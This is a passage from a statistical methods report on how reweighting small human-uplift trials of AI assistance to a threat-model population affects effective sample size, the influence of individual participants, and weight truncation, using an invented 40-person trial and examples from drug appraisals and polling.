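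The three-trait example from the previous section loses precision faster. With one trait, 8 of the 40 participants have a weight of 3 and the other 32 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 40 and their squares sum to 80, so ESS is 20 across both arms. If the traits are independent, each further trait doubles the average squared weight, so ESS falls to 10 with two traits and 5 with three, or 2.5 per arm.

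| Traits weighted on | Design effect | ESS of 40 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 |
| One | 2 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 10 |
| Three | 8 | 5 |

These figures assume that every profile appears exactly as often as expected. A trial of 40 cannot meet this assumption, because the expected number of people with all three traits is 0.3.

### Arms and teams

The precision of an uplift estimate depends on both arms of the trial. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) recommends reporting effective sample size (ESS) separately for the treatment and control groups. In its example, the weights implied by an ordinary regression give the treatment group an ESS of 98% of its actual sample size, but the control group only 48%.

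In the invented trial, both arms have an ESS of 5.3 because they have the same mix of people. If random assignment had put three near-threshold people in the AI arm and one in the other, and the analyst had computed the weights separately by arm, ESS would be 7.7 with AI and 2.7 without it. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two arms' variances, so the arm with the lower ESS has more effect on the precision of the uplift estimate. That estimate would be about as precise as one from 4.0 equally weighted people in each arm, which is fewer than the average ESS of 5.2.

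A single ESS for the whole trial can also be wrong because, as *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) points out, the two arms' weights may be on different scales. If all 20 people in one arm have a weight of 1 and all 20 in the other have a weight of 0.5, weighting does not reduce the ESS of either arm, because everyone counts equally within each arm. But the formula gives 36 for the whole trial, not 40. Normalizing the weights within each arm first does not fully solve the problem, since a single figure still hides a low ESS in one arm.

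When a trial randomizes teams, the analyst should weight and count teams instead of individuals, because members of a team share a result or at least affect each other's results. For example, a trial might have six teams per arm, one of them near-threshold, under a threat model in which 60% of attacking teams are near-threshold. The near-threshold team then gets a weight of 0.60/(1/6) = 3.6, and each of the other five gets 0.40/(5/6) = 0.48. The weights sum to 6 and their squares sum to 14.1, so ESS is 6²/14.1 = 2.6 teams per arm.

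If each team had four members, each arm would still have only six independent results. An analyst who counted people would wrongly report an ESS of about 10 per arm.

### What the formula leaves out

Computational statisticians use the same formula in importance sampling, which draws random samples from one distribution and weights them to represent another. The same ratio of densities defines the weights in a transported estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines the approximations behind the formula and concludes that it is hard to regard the result as even a reasonable approximation of the quantity it stands for. Several of the paper's objections apply to trials.

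Kish's formula ignores the outcome, so it gives a set of weights the same ESS for every question, even though the weights may work well for one question and very badly for another. Its assumption of equal variances is never quite right for yes-or-no results, because their variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The variance is 0.25 when the success rate is 50%, but 0.0475 when it is 5% or 95%.

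Suppose near-threshold people in the AI arm succeed 50% of the time and novices 5% of the time. With two near-threshold people and 18 novices, the variance of the weighted success rate is

$$\frac{0.6^2\times 0.25}{2}+\frac{0.4^2\times 0.0475}{18}\approx 0.045.$$

Elvira and colleagues define the true ESS as the number of draws from the target population that would give an equally precise estimate. The overall success rate among attackers would be 32%, so one random attacker's result has a variance of 0.218. The weighted estimate has a variance of 0.045, so the weighted arm is worth 0.218/0.045, or 4.8 attackers. Zhang and colleagues compare the weighted estimate with a smaller, unweighted sample like the original one. The success rate among volunteers would be 9.5%, so by this standard the arm is worth only 1.9 volunteers. Both figures would change greatly if the near-threshold people succeeded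 95% of the time and the novices 50%.

| Near-threshold success rate | Novice success rate | Kish's ESS | Equivalent number of random attackers | Equivalent number of random volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 50% | 5.3 | 16 | 23 |

In the second row, the heavily weighted people are also the predictable ones, as in Colnet and colleagues' trauma simulations. This makes the weighted rate more precise than the average of 20 random volunteers. Kish's formula cannot reflect this gain in precision because its result never exceeds $n$.

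The formula also does not account for any precision gained from covariates that predict the outcome. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for reweighting surveys, notes that Kish's design effect assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. In the extreme case where every near-threshold person succeeded and every novice failed, the weighted success rate would be exactly 60% in any trial that included both profiles. Kish's ESS would still be 5.3, even though the estimate would have no sampling error.

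*Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata* (2026) also warns that the ESS formula ignores sampling variability in the weights. An arm of 20 with one, two, three or four near-threshold people has an ESS of 2.7, 5.3, 7.7 or 10, and all four counts are fairly likely if the true share is 10%. This does not always make ESS too high, because Colnet and colleagues proved that weights based on counted shares can be more precise than weights based on the true shares. But an ESS calculated from a fitted selection model does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

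ESS also does not measure bias. The unweighted estimate always has the highest possible ESS, even when it describes the wrong population. Leaving out an important effect modifier usually raises ESS. Elvira and colleagues add that dividing by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, introduces a bias that the ESS formula omits and that can be considerable in small samples.

ESS is most misleading when nobody in the arm has a profile that is common in the target. If all 20 people in an arm are novices, they have equal weights and ESS is 20, the maximum, even though the arm contains no information about the 60% of attackers who are near-threshold. Replacing one novice with a near-threshold participant would provide some information about that group but reduce ESS to 2.7.

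When weights depend on several traits, it is harder to notice that a group is missing from the trial. Suppose an analyst weights a trial of 40 people on three traits, multiplying the ratios for the separate traits to get each person's weight. Four people have two of the traits, 15 have one and 21 have none. ESS is 11.3, more than twice the expected figure of 5, because the trial includes nobody with all three traits. Replacing one of the 21 with a person who has all three would lower ESS to 4.2, although the trial would then represent attackers better.

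The general reason, according to Elvira and colleagues, is that the formula uses only the weights and not where the sample lies. Hofstede (2026), in the master's thesis *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, developed a "targeted" ESS for studies in which researchers do not control who gets the treatment, but reports that even this version cannot detect severe gaps in overlap or a badly specified model for the weights. An analyst therefore has to check for missing profiles separately, by listing the target profiles and counting the people in each arm who have each one.

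### Other ways to calculate ESS

Zhang and colleagues propose three alternatives that do not assume equal variances and that work for statistics other than a mean. The simplest compares the variance of the unweighted estimate with that of the weighted one:

$$\text{ESS} = n\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{unweighted}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{weighted}})}.$$

The analyst can use any variance formula that suits the data and treats the weights correctly. A person with a weight of 3 counts three times in the estimate but is still only one observation.

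Their second method uses bootstrapping. The analyst creates many artificial datasets by drawing participants at random from the trial with replacement, and computes the unweighted estimate in each. The analyst then keeps removing a few people from each arm and repeating the calculation until the unweighted estimate varies as much as the weighted one. The sample size at that point is the ESS.

The third method does the same with algebra. It takes a formula for the unweighted variance, multiplies every count in it by a fraction $p$, and solves for the $p$ that makes the result equal to the weighted variance. ESS is then $np$.

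Zhang and colleagues tried all the methods on a simulated drug trial with 500 patients aged 45 to 75, reweighted to resemble patients aged 45 to 55. Kish's formula gave an ESS of 186, the variance comparison and the scaling method each gave 201, and resampling gave 233. They took these results as broad agreement that about 40% of the information remained after weighting.

The two results of 201 are not independent evidence, though, because the scaling method had to give the same answer as the variance comparison in that example. The outcome was a log odds ratio, whose variance formula adds the reciprocals of the counts of successes and failures, so multiplying every count by $p$ divides the variance by $p$. The resampling figure was higher mainly because bootstrapping gave a larger variance for the unweighted estimate in the full sample, 0.077 instead of 0.065.

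A trial with 20 people per arm is a much harder case. The variance comparison needs a variance for each weighted success rate, often estimated with the robust or "sandwich" formula. For each participant, this formula multiplies the squared normalized weight by the squared difference between that person's result and the arm's weighted rate, then adds up the products. In the invented trial, the resulting ESS is 3.8 for the AI arm, somewhat below Kish's 5.3, and 60 for the arm without AI, three times the number of people in that arm.

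The figure of 60 arises because both near-threshold people without AI failed. The data therefore show no variation in the group that holds 60% of the weight, and the formula treats that group's success rate as almost certain. Two more people could easily have changed this. For the uplift itself, the variance comparison gives 12.3 for the whole trial, close to the 10.6 that Kish's formula gives for all 40 participants, so an analyst who looked only at the total would see no problem. Zhang and colleagues advise investigating when one version of ESS is, for example, 50% larger than another, and this comparison is worth making separately for each arm.

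Resampling at this size also causes problems for analyses that use odds ratios, which are undefined when an arm has no successes. Three of the 20 people without AI succeeded. If resampling shrank that arm to five people, about 44% of the resampled arms would have no successes.

A simpler measure is one divided by the largest normalized weight, which *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists as another approximation of ESS. In the invented trial, this is 1/0.30, or 3.3 per arm, and in the team example it is 1.7. It is never higher than Kish's figure. It has the same limitations, since it also uses only the weights, but it shows directly how much the most heavily weighted participant counts.

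### The Pareto diagnostic

Kish's formula always gives a number between 1 and $n$, so it cannot detect an estimator with infinite variance, which Elvira and colleagues consider a major defect. Weights can have infinite variance if the sample rarely includes some kinds of members of the target population, and rarer kinds have ever larger weights. Most samples then miss the largest weights and look fine, but when a sample includes one, it shifts the estimate.

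*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows that this can happen with ordinary distributions. In one example with two exponential distributions, the plain importance sampling estimate still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

The diagnostic from Vehtari and colleagues measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest fifth of the weights (a smaller fraction if there are more than 225 weights). The fitted shape parameter, $k$, is larger when the tail is heavier. If $k$ is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. If it is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, and if it is 1 or more, the mean doesn't exist either. In simulations, they found that estimates remain usable up to a $k$ of about 0.7 if the analyst also smooths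 the largest weights, and they recommend a warning above that level.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* is about simulations, where a computer can draw thousands more samples if the diagnostic indicates a problem. *Differentiable Pareto-Smoothed Weighting for High-Dimensional Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2024) applies the smoothing technique to weights for treatment effects, but the diagnostic still needs enough large weights to fit a curve, and the top fifth of an arm of 20 is only four weights.

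Vehtari and colleagues stabilize the estimate of $k$ in small samples by pulling it toward 0.5, as if ten more tail observations supported that value. An arm of 20 has only four tail observations, so the unadjusted estimate has to exceed 1.2 before the adjusted one passes 0.7. The tail could therefore be so heavy that its fitted distribution has no mean, and the warning might still not appear.

The diagnostic is also a poor match for weights based on a few fixed profiles. The four largest weights in each arm of the invented trial are 6, 6, 0.44 and 0.44, which do not form a useful tail. The diagnostic is better suited to weights from a selection model with continuous covariates, such as years of experience. Even then, a high $k$ in a small trial is a reason for concern, but a low $k$ is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

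### How far ESS falls in drug appraisals

The best record of ESS in practice comes from medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new drugs for the health service in England. If no trial compares a new drug with its competitor, the manufacturer often submits a matching-adjusted indirect comparison, which reweights patients in the manufacturer's trial to match the published averages from the competitor's trial.

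*Population Adjustment Methods for Indirect Comparisons* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all 268 NICE appraisals published between January 2010 and April 2018. Sixteen used this kind of reweighting with patient data from only some of the trials, and nine of those reported an ESS. The ESS was a median of 74% lower than the original sample size, with an interquartile range of 48% to 85% and a full range of 8% to 94%. In one case the ESS was 4. The other seven appraisals could have had larger or smaller reductions.

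The fall from 20 to 5.3 in the invented trial is also 74%, so its weights are not unusual by the standards of drug appraisals, but it starts with far fewer participants. *Comparative efficacy and safety of acoramidis vs. tafamidis* reports a fall from 421 patients to 209 (50%) in the treatment arm of a heart disease trial and from 211 to 89 (58%) in the placebo arm. Both arms still have an ESS much larger than the invented trial's full sample.

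According to Phillippo and colleagues, a large percentage fall in ESS suggests poor overlap between the populations, while a small absolute ESS means that the result depends on a few people and may be unstable. Rules of thumb that use only one of these figures can mislead. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) flags an ESS below 25% of the sample and treats one below 10% as worse. Each arm of the invented trial keeps 26%, so it would not be flagged, even though its ESS is only 5.3. *Nonparametric Estimation of Population Average Dose-Response Curves using Entropy Balancing Weights* (2020) associates an ESS below 100 with low power and highly variable estimates, but a trial of 40 people is below that limit before any weighting.

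Some analysts of small trials choose not to reweight. *Comparative Effectiveness of Remestemcel-L-rknd versus Ruxolitinib in Pediatric Patients* compares two drugs using trials of 49 and 55 patients. It cites NICE's Decision Support Unit, which found that weighting reduced ESS by an average of 80% in several published applications (range 57% to 98%). An 80% reduction would have left an ESS of about ten, so the analysts used a regression model instead.

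Low ESS remains a concern in recent appraisals. Kroi, van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed 27 NICE cancer appraisals since 2022 in *Navigating the PAIC Maze, Revisited*, presented at a November 2026 conference of ISPOR, a health economics research society. Matching-adjusted comparisons appeared in 20 of the appraisals. The independent groups that assess the evidence for NICE often accepted population adjustment as the best available option but judged the results highly uncertain, with the reduction in ESS among their main concerns.

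In *Weighting for Godot*, presented at the same conference, Soboil, Wang and Chirila found that NICE committees had sometimes requested reweighting despite clear limits in the data. They call a small absolute ESS a clear indicator that the method's assumptions are untenable. This is too strong as a general rule, because a small ESS is evidence against the assumptions only if weighting caused it. Five people drawn at random from the target population would have an ESS of 5 without violating any assumption.

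Analysts may also be tempted to leave out covariates when ESS is low. In one appraisal that Phillippo and colleagues reviewed, the manufacturer asked experts to rank covariates by importance, added them to the model one at a time and used ESS to decide on the final list. Phillippo and colleagues object that the covariates that reduce ESS most are those that differ most between the populations, which makes them the most important to adjust for among covariates with a similar influence on the outcome or the treatment effect. In the invented trial, ignoring the difference between near-threshold people and novices would restore the ESS to 20 per arm and move the estimate from 32 points back to 10.

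## How a few participants can decide the estimate

An ESS of 5.3 per arm describes the precision of the invented trial as a whole, but it does not identify the four people on whom the result depends.

A participant's pull on the arm's weighted success rate is

$$\text{pull}_i = \tilde w_i\,(Y_i - \bar Y_w),$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the participant's normalized weight, $Y_i$ is the result (1 or 0) and $\bar Y_w$ is the weighted success rate of the arm.

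The AI arm has a weighted success rate of 38.9%, and each near-threshold participant has 30% of the weight. The one who succeeded raises the rate by 18 percentage points (0.30 × (1 − 0.389)), and the one who failed lowers it by 12 points. A novice who succeeded raises it by only 1.4 points.

The arm without AI has a success rate of 6.7%. Its two near-threshold participants both failed, and each lowers the rate by only 2 percentage points. A novice who succeeded in that arm changes the rate by about as much, with less than a thirteenth of the weight. As *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* notes, a large weight does not by itself make someone influential. These two participants have little influence because they failed in an arm where almost everybody failed. If one of them had succeeded, the estimate would have been very different.

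### One changed result

If the near-threshold participant who succeeded with AI had failed, the transported uplift would have been 2 points instead of 32. If both near-threshold participants with AI had succeeded, it would have been 62. If one near-threshold participant without AI had succeeded, it would also have been 2. Changing one novice's result moves the estimate by 2.2 points. Without weights, changing any one participant's result moves it by 5.

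Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of near-threshold successes with and without AI. If the novices' results stay the same, the transported uplift in percentage points is

$$2.2 + 30\,(a-b).$$

With two near-threshold people per arm, the estimate can only be −58, −28, 2, 32 or 62 points. One person's result can move it from 2, which a reader might find reassuring, to 32, which they might find alarming.

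### How easily chance does this

Suppose that AI makes no difference to near-threshold people, and half of them succeed with or without it. A pair then has no successes with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. The AI pair has one more success than the other pair with probability 4/16 and two more with probability 1/16. So in 5 trials out of 16, chance raises the uplift estimate by at least 30 points. In another 5 it lowers the estimate by at least 30 points, and the pairs tie in only 6.

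If each arm had 12 near-threshold people, as in a trial that matched the attacker population, a spurious uplift of 30 points would require a lead of six successes, which would happen in about 1% of trials.

Rare success makes the problem worse in a different way. Suppose near-threshold people succeed 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it. This real difference should add 6 points to the transported uplift, but the two pairs can only contribute a multiple of 30. They contribute nothing in 58% of trials, 30 points or more in 30%, and −30 or less in 12%. Most trials miss the effect entirely, and those that find it overstate it at least fivefold. (If the success rate were 10% in both arms, the AI pair would lead in 16% of trials, so false leads are less common than at 50%. They are just much larger compared with any effect that is likely to exist.)

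A few participants can decide the estimate partly because the outcome is yes-or-no, which counts someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who never starts. Several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favored measuring performance on subtasks in complex, multi-step tasks. If the outcome were the share of five steps completed, a near-threshold person who failed only the last step would lower the arm's result by 6 points instead of 30. But this outcome measures progress, and an attacker may need to complete every step.

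### A poll with one very heavy respondent

A poll from the 2016 US presidential election shows the same problem in a much larger sample. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times repeatedly polled a panel of around 3,000 people, one of whom was a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Donald Trump. The panel had few young black men, so his weight was up to 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest, according to New York Times figures quoted in Miller (2016), *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*. He could improve Trump's margin by a point, and he alone raised Trump's support among black voters to double digits.

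The Los Angeles Times, which cosponsored the poll, defended it in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016). It said the 19-year-old's effect on Trump's overall support was often less than a point, and that another young black man with a large weight supported Hillary Clinton and pushed the result the other way. In *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted that one respondent's influence can never be zero, but argued that a better estimation method would have made it smaller.

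A participant's influence on the estimate depends on their share of the total weight. In the poll of 3,000 people, a respondent with 30 times the average weight held 1% of the total, and the dispute was about roughly one percentage point. In a trial arm of 20, a near-threshold participant with only 6 times the average weight holds 30% of the total.

### Moods, skills and broken rules

Two near-threshold participants per arm are too few for individual differences to average out in a single trial. One who slept badly or misread the instructions may fail a task they would normally complete. In the AI arm, that failure lowers the estimated uplift among attackers by 30 points.

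Prior skill with AI can have the opposite effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited biology novices, but some had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models. One of its two cohorts had only ten people, so a single skilled prompter could matter even without weights. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training on language models before randomizing them. This should narrow the differences in skill, but it probably can't make a beginner equal to someone with months of practice.

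Participants in the arm without AI may also use it secretly. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. If a near-threshold person in the arm without AI used a chatbot and succeeded, the transported uplift would fall from 32 points to 2, and the unweighted uplift from 10 to 5. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other may also help each other.

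Researchers can monitor participants and remove those who break the rules. Some also offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty and have their data excluded. These precautions are sensible, but excluding one of the two near-threshold people in an arm leaves the other with 60% of the weight.

Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study of AI assistance in reproducing published research. All five participants were coauthors, and the paper acknowledges that what the study was expected to show may have influenced them. In a reweighted trial, one heavily weighted participant who is unusually enthusiastic or skeptical about AI could bias the estimate.

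### Checks on the weights

An analyst can check for dominant participants before seeing any results. The simplest measure is the largest normalized weight in each arm, which is 0.30 in the invented trial and would be 0.05 with equal weights. The analyst can also add up the few largest weights. Here, the top two participants in each arm have 60% of its total weight, compared with 10% if everyone counted equally.

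In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) propose testing whether a simulation has enough draws by dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights. They average this ratio over repeated samples and suggest a cutoff such as 0.01. They prefer this test to the variance estimated from the sample, which can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong. In one of their examples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million draws and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

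The cutoff of 0.01 is no use for a small trial, because an arm needs at least 100 people to reach it even with equal weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample in which a single rare value makes up about half of the target distribution. A sample that misses this value has equal weights, so it passes the test. An arm of novices gets the highest possible ESS in the same way.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) groups Kish's ESS (5.3 per arm here) and the inverse of the largest weight (3.3 per arm) with perplexity, a measure based on the entropy of the weights (9.4). The inverse of the largest weight is the most conservative of the three and seems the right choice if the worry is that one person will decide the result.

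A single participant can dominate a larger trial too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated studies with about 500 participants. When they built the weights by multiplying the results of separately fitted models, the largest normalized weight was sometimes close to one, so nearly all the information came from one person.

### Leaving people out

Once the results are in, the analyst can remove each participant in turn and recalculate the uplift. The analyst should re-estimate the weights each time, separately in each arm. Otherwise, removing one near-threshold person reduces the near-threshold group's share of the arm from 60% to 43%.

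The table covers the invented trial, where the full estimate is 32 points. The last column keeps everyone in the trial but reverses one person's result.

| Participant | Number of such people | Uplift without one of them, old weights | Uplift without one of them, new weights | Uplift if one had the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-threshold, AI, succeeded | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Near-threshold, AI, failed | 1 | 49 | 62 | 62 |
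| Near-threshold, no AI, failed | 2 | 29 | 32 | 2 |
| Novice, AI, succeeded | 4 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| Novice, AI, failed | 14 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Novice, no AI, succeeded | 3 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Novice, no AI, failed | 15 | 32 | 32 | 30 |

With new weights, 38 of the 40 removals leave the estimate between 30 and 34 points. The other two move it to 2 and 62. Reporting only the average change would hide these two results, so the report should include the full range.

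Leave-one-out estimates can also miss a participant's influence. Removing either of the two near-threshold participants without AI leaves the estimate unchanged, because the other also failed and takes on the full 60% weight. But if either had succeeded, the estimated uplift would have fallen to 2 points. The last column is therefore also worth calculating for yes-or-no results.

Removing people one at a time can also miss the influence of a group. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024), which examines methods for tracking a policy's effects over time, reports a case in which removing single observations shifted the estimate by up to 32%. Two other groups, of 42 and 33 observations, also contributed to the estimate, but single removals may not have revealed their influence because it was spread across so many observations.

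An extension is to remove several people at once. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the smallest sets of observations whose removal could overturn published results in economics. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one of the 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. They found that ordinary standard errors do not reflect this sensitivity, which can arise even in a large dataset with a correct model.

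Broderick and colleagues had to use an approximation because trying every set of four observations out of 400 would mean rerunning the analysis more than a billion times. A trial of 40 people has only 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so a computer can try them all.

In the invented trial, it takes removing three participants to make the transported uplift negative, provided that every profile still appears in both arms. It also takes three for the unweighted uplift, so the two estimates are equally robust by that test. But removing one participant can cut the transported uplift by 30 points and the unweighted uplift by only 4. If the size of the uplift matters for a decision, checking whether its sign changes is not enough.

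*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* recommends plotting each participant's influence, then plotting influence against each covariate to see what kinds of people are influential. *lmw* (2023) describes software that draws the first plot for regression estimates and labels the most influential participants.

For a small uplift trial, a plot of weight against outcome, with one panel per arm, may be enough to show whether a few participants decide the estimate. Each participant is a dot, with successes in one row, failures in another, and the largest weights on the far right. In the invented trial, the AI panel would have one dot at the far right of each row, while the other panel would have both of its high-weight dots in the failure row.

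### Why deleting influential people does not help

One near-threshold success accounts for 30 of the 32 points. Dropping that participant as an outlier gives the other near-threshold person in the AI arm 60% of that arm's weight, and the new estimate of 2 points depends on one failure instead of one success and one failure. Dropping all four near-threshold people gives a stable estimate of 5.6 points, but that is only the uplift among novices.

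An analyst who chooses whom to drop after seeing the results could also abuse that choice, by dropping the success to get a low estimate or the failure to get a high one. There can be good reasons to exclude someone, such as proven cheating, but researchers should set the exclusion rules in advance and apply them to novices too.

Broderick and colleagues advise keeping results that depend on a few observations, but treating them as less applicable to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied. This is awkward for a transported estimate, which is meant to describe a different population.

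Because only four people matter so much here, researchers can examine each one closely. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* recorded detailed terminal logs of its participants' sessions, partly to address concerns about bias. Researchers could use similar logs to check whether the near-threshold participant who succeeded with AI got past a real obstacle with its help or hardly used it, and whether the one who failed was stuck or had given up. This could reveal a misunderstanding or a broken rule that the weights would otherwise magnify, though it would not make two people representative of 60% of attackers.

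The more direct remedy is to recruit more near-threshold participants. With three in each arm instead of two, each one's share of the weight would fall from 30% to 20%, and with six it would fall to 10%.

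## Trimming and truncating weights

An analyst who cannot recruit more near-threshold participants can limit how much the existing ones count. Trimming drops participants whose weights exceed a cap, while truncation keeps them but lowers their weights to the cap. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011), for example, uses "trimming" for what this report calls truncation.

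In the invented trial, trimming weights above 3 removes all four near-threshold participants and leaves only the novices' uplift of 5.6 points.

Truncating the weights at 3 lowers the four largest from 6 to 3. The near-threshold participants then account for 6 of the 14 units of weight in each arm, or 43%, down from 60%. ESS per arm rises from 5.3 to 9.1, and the estimate falls to 24.6 points. With a cap of 1, the near-threshold share is 20%, ESS per arm is 18.0 and the estimate is 14.4 points.

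### Both methods change the population

Trimming clearly changes the population that the estimate describes, because no near-threshold people are left. Truncation does so less visibly. If $p_R(x)$ is the trial share of profile $x$ and $c$ is the cap, the truncated estimate describes a population in which that profile has the share

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\min\{w(x),\,c\}\;p_R(x)}{\sum_{x'} \min\{w(x'),\,c\}\;p_R(x')}.$$

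With weights capped at 3, near-threshold people have a combined weight of 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 and novices have 0.44 × 0.90 = 0.40, or 43% and 57% of the total. The 24.6-point estimate therefore applies to a population that is 43% near-threshold, not the one in the threat model.

Statisticians disagree about how to describe this. According to *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, truncation keeps the original target population and may add bias, whereas trimming changes what is being estimated. Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, lists a shift in the target population among the limitations of truncation. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, since the 24.6 points are a biased estimate for a population with 60% near-threshold attackers or an unbiased one for a population with 43%. But a report that calls the number "uplift among attackers" without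 giving the 43% will mislead its readers. The group left after trimming is easier to describe because it contains only novices.

Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020) point out in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* that weighting schemes can have different targets only when the effect varies between people, but such variation is the reason for reweighting the trial.

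### What a cap gains and costs

Let $s$ be the near-threshold share of the weight after capping, and let $D$ be the true uplift among near-threshold people minus the true uplift among novices. If the novices' true uplift is $\tau_0$, the capped estimate is $\tau_0 + sD$ on average, while the uplift in the target population is $\tau_0 + 0.6D$. The difference is the bias:

$$\text{bias} = (s-0.6)\,D.$$

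For the variance, suppose that each result has the maximum variance of 0.25. The near-threshold uplift compares two people with two others, so its variance is 0.25/2 + 0.25/2 = 0.25. The novice uplift compares 18 people with 18 others, so its variance is 0.25/9. Combining them with shares of $s$ and $1-s$ gives

$$\text{variance} = 0.25\left[s^2 + \frac{(1-s)^2}{9}\right].$$

A lower cap reduces the variance and increases the bias. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points for three possible values of $D$.

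| Cap | Near-threshold share | ESS per arm | Estimated uplift | Typical error if D is 20 | Typical error if D is 50 | Typical error if D is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5.3 | 32.2 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 43% | 9.1 | 24.6 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| 2 | 33% | 12.5 | 20.4 | 21 | 24 | 29 |
| 1 | 20% | 18.0 | 14.4 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.44 (equal weights) | 10% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 19 | 30 | 43 |

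By this measure, not weighting is better than full weighting unless $D$ exceeds about 53 points. That threshold equals the standard error of the trial's own estimate of $D$, which is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25/9}$, or 0.53. The two match because raising the near-threshold share from 10% to 60% removes a bias of $0.5D$ but adds half of the error in the estimated difference between the groups. Full weighting is therefore worthwhile only if the difference between the groups is larger than the typical error in measuring it.

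The share with the lowest mean squared error is

$$s^* = 0.1 + 0.5\,\frac{D^2}{D^2+0.278},$$

where 0.278 is the squared standard error of the estimate of $D$. If $D$ is 20 points, the best share is 16%, which corresponds to a cap of 0.8. If $D$ is 50, the best cap is about 2, and if $D$ is 80 it is about 3.3.

The trial's estimate of $D$ is 44 points (50 minus 5.6), with a standard error of 53. One standard error either way gives a range of −8 to 97 points. Across that range, the best cap varies from 0.44, which means no reweighting, to 3.8. Data from four near-threshold people are too few to narrow the best cap further.

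These figures also depend on the assumed variance of 0.25, which overstates the benefit of capping when $D$ is large. Suppose near-threshold people succeed 90% of the time with AI and 10% without it, and novices succeed 20% of the time either way. $D$ is then 80 points, but near-threshold results have a variance of only 0.09. The typical error is 19 points with full weighting and 42 points without weighting, and the best cap is about 4.6.

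With ten times as many participants in the same proportions, full weighting would beat no weighting once $D$ exceeded 17 points. If $D$ were 50, the best cap would rise from 2 to 4.9. Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, likewise note that larger datasets generally need less truncation. We therefore can't assume that a cap that worked well in a study of thousands of patients will suit an arm of 20.

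The same tradeoff appears in simulations of reweighting a randomized trial to another population. Remiro-Azócar found that truncation made estimates much more precise when the two populations overlapped poorly, but also biased them considerably.

### Percentile caps

A popular rule lowers every weight above a chosen percentile to that percentile. Cole and Hernán helped establish the practice in 2008. They truncated weights at a series of quantiles to study the tradeoff between bias and variance, as *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (2017) recounts. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* gives capping weights at the 99th percentile as an example of common practice. *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024) recommends capping at the 95th percentile when weights are extreme, partly because capping at high percentiles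 did little harm in its simulations even where it did not help.

Lee and colleagues tested weight caps from the 99th percentile down to the 50th on simulated datasets of 500 people with ten covariates. They estimated the weights in several ways, including a logistic regression that left out interactions and curved relationships between the covariates. Capping hardly reduced the bias when the true relationships were simple, but when they were moderately complex, a cap at the 87th percentile reduced the bias of the logistic regression from 30.3% to 6.5%. In a scenario of intermediate complexity, the best cap was at the 95th percentile. Capping below the best percentile increased the bias substantially in every scenario.

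Capping helped in those simulations largely because the logistic model was wrong and gave some people too much weight. A more flexible method, boosted regression trees, did not benefit from capping. Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should concentrate on improving the model behind the weights. In the invented trial, the weights, including the weight of 6 that the threat model requires, come directly from counting two profiles, so a cap has no such mistake to correct.

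Percentile caps also behave oddly in an arm of 20. In the invented trial, the two largest weights are both 6, so the 99th and 95th percentiles are also 6 and neither cap changes anything. The 90th percentile falls between the 18th weight, which is 0.44, and the 19th, which is 6. Statistical packages handle this gap in different ways:

| How the 90th percentile is computed | Cap | Estimated uplift |
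|---|---|---|
| The 18th weight | 0.44 | 10.0 |
| A tenth of the way to the 19th weight (the default in R) | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| Halfway | 3.2 | 25.4 |
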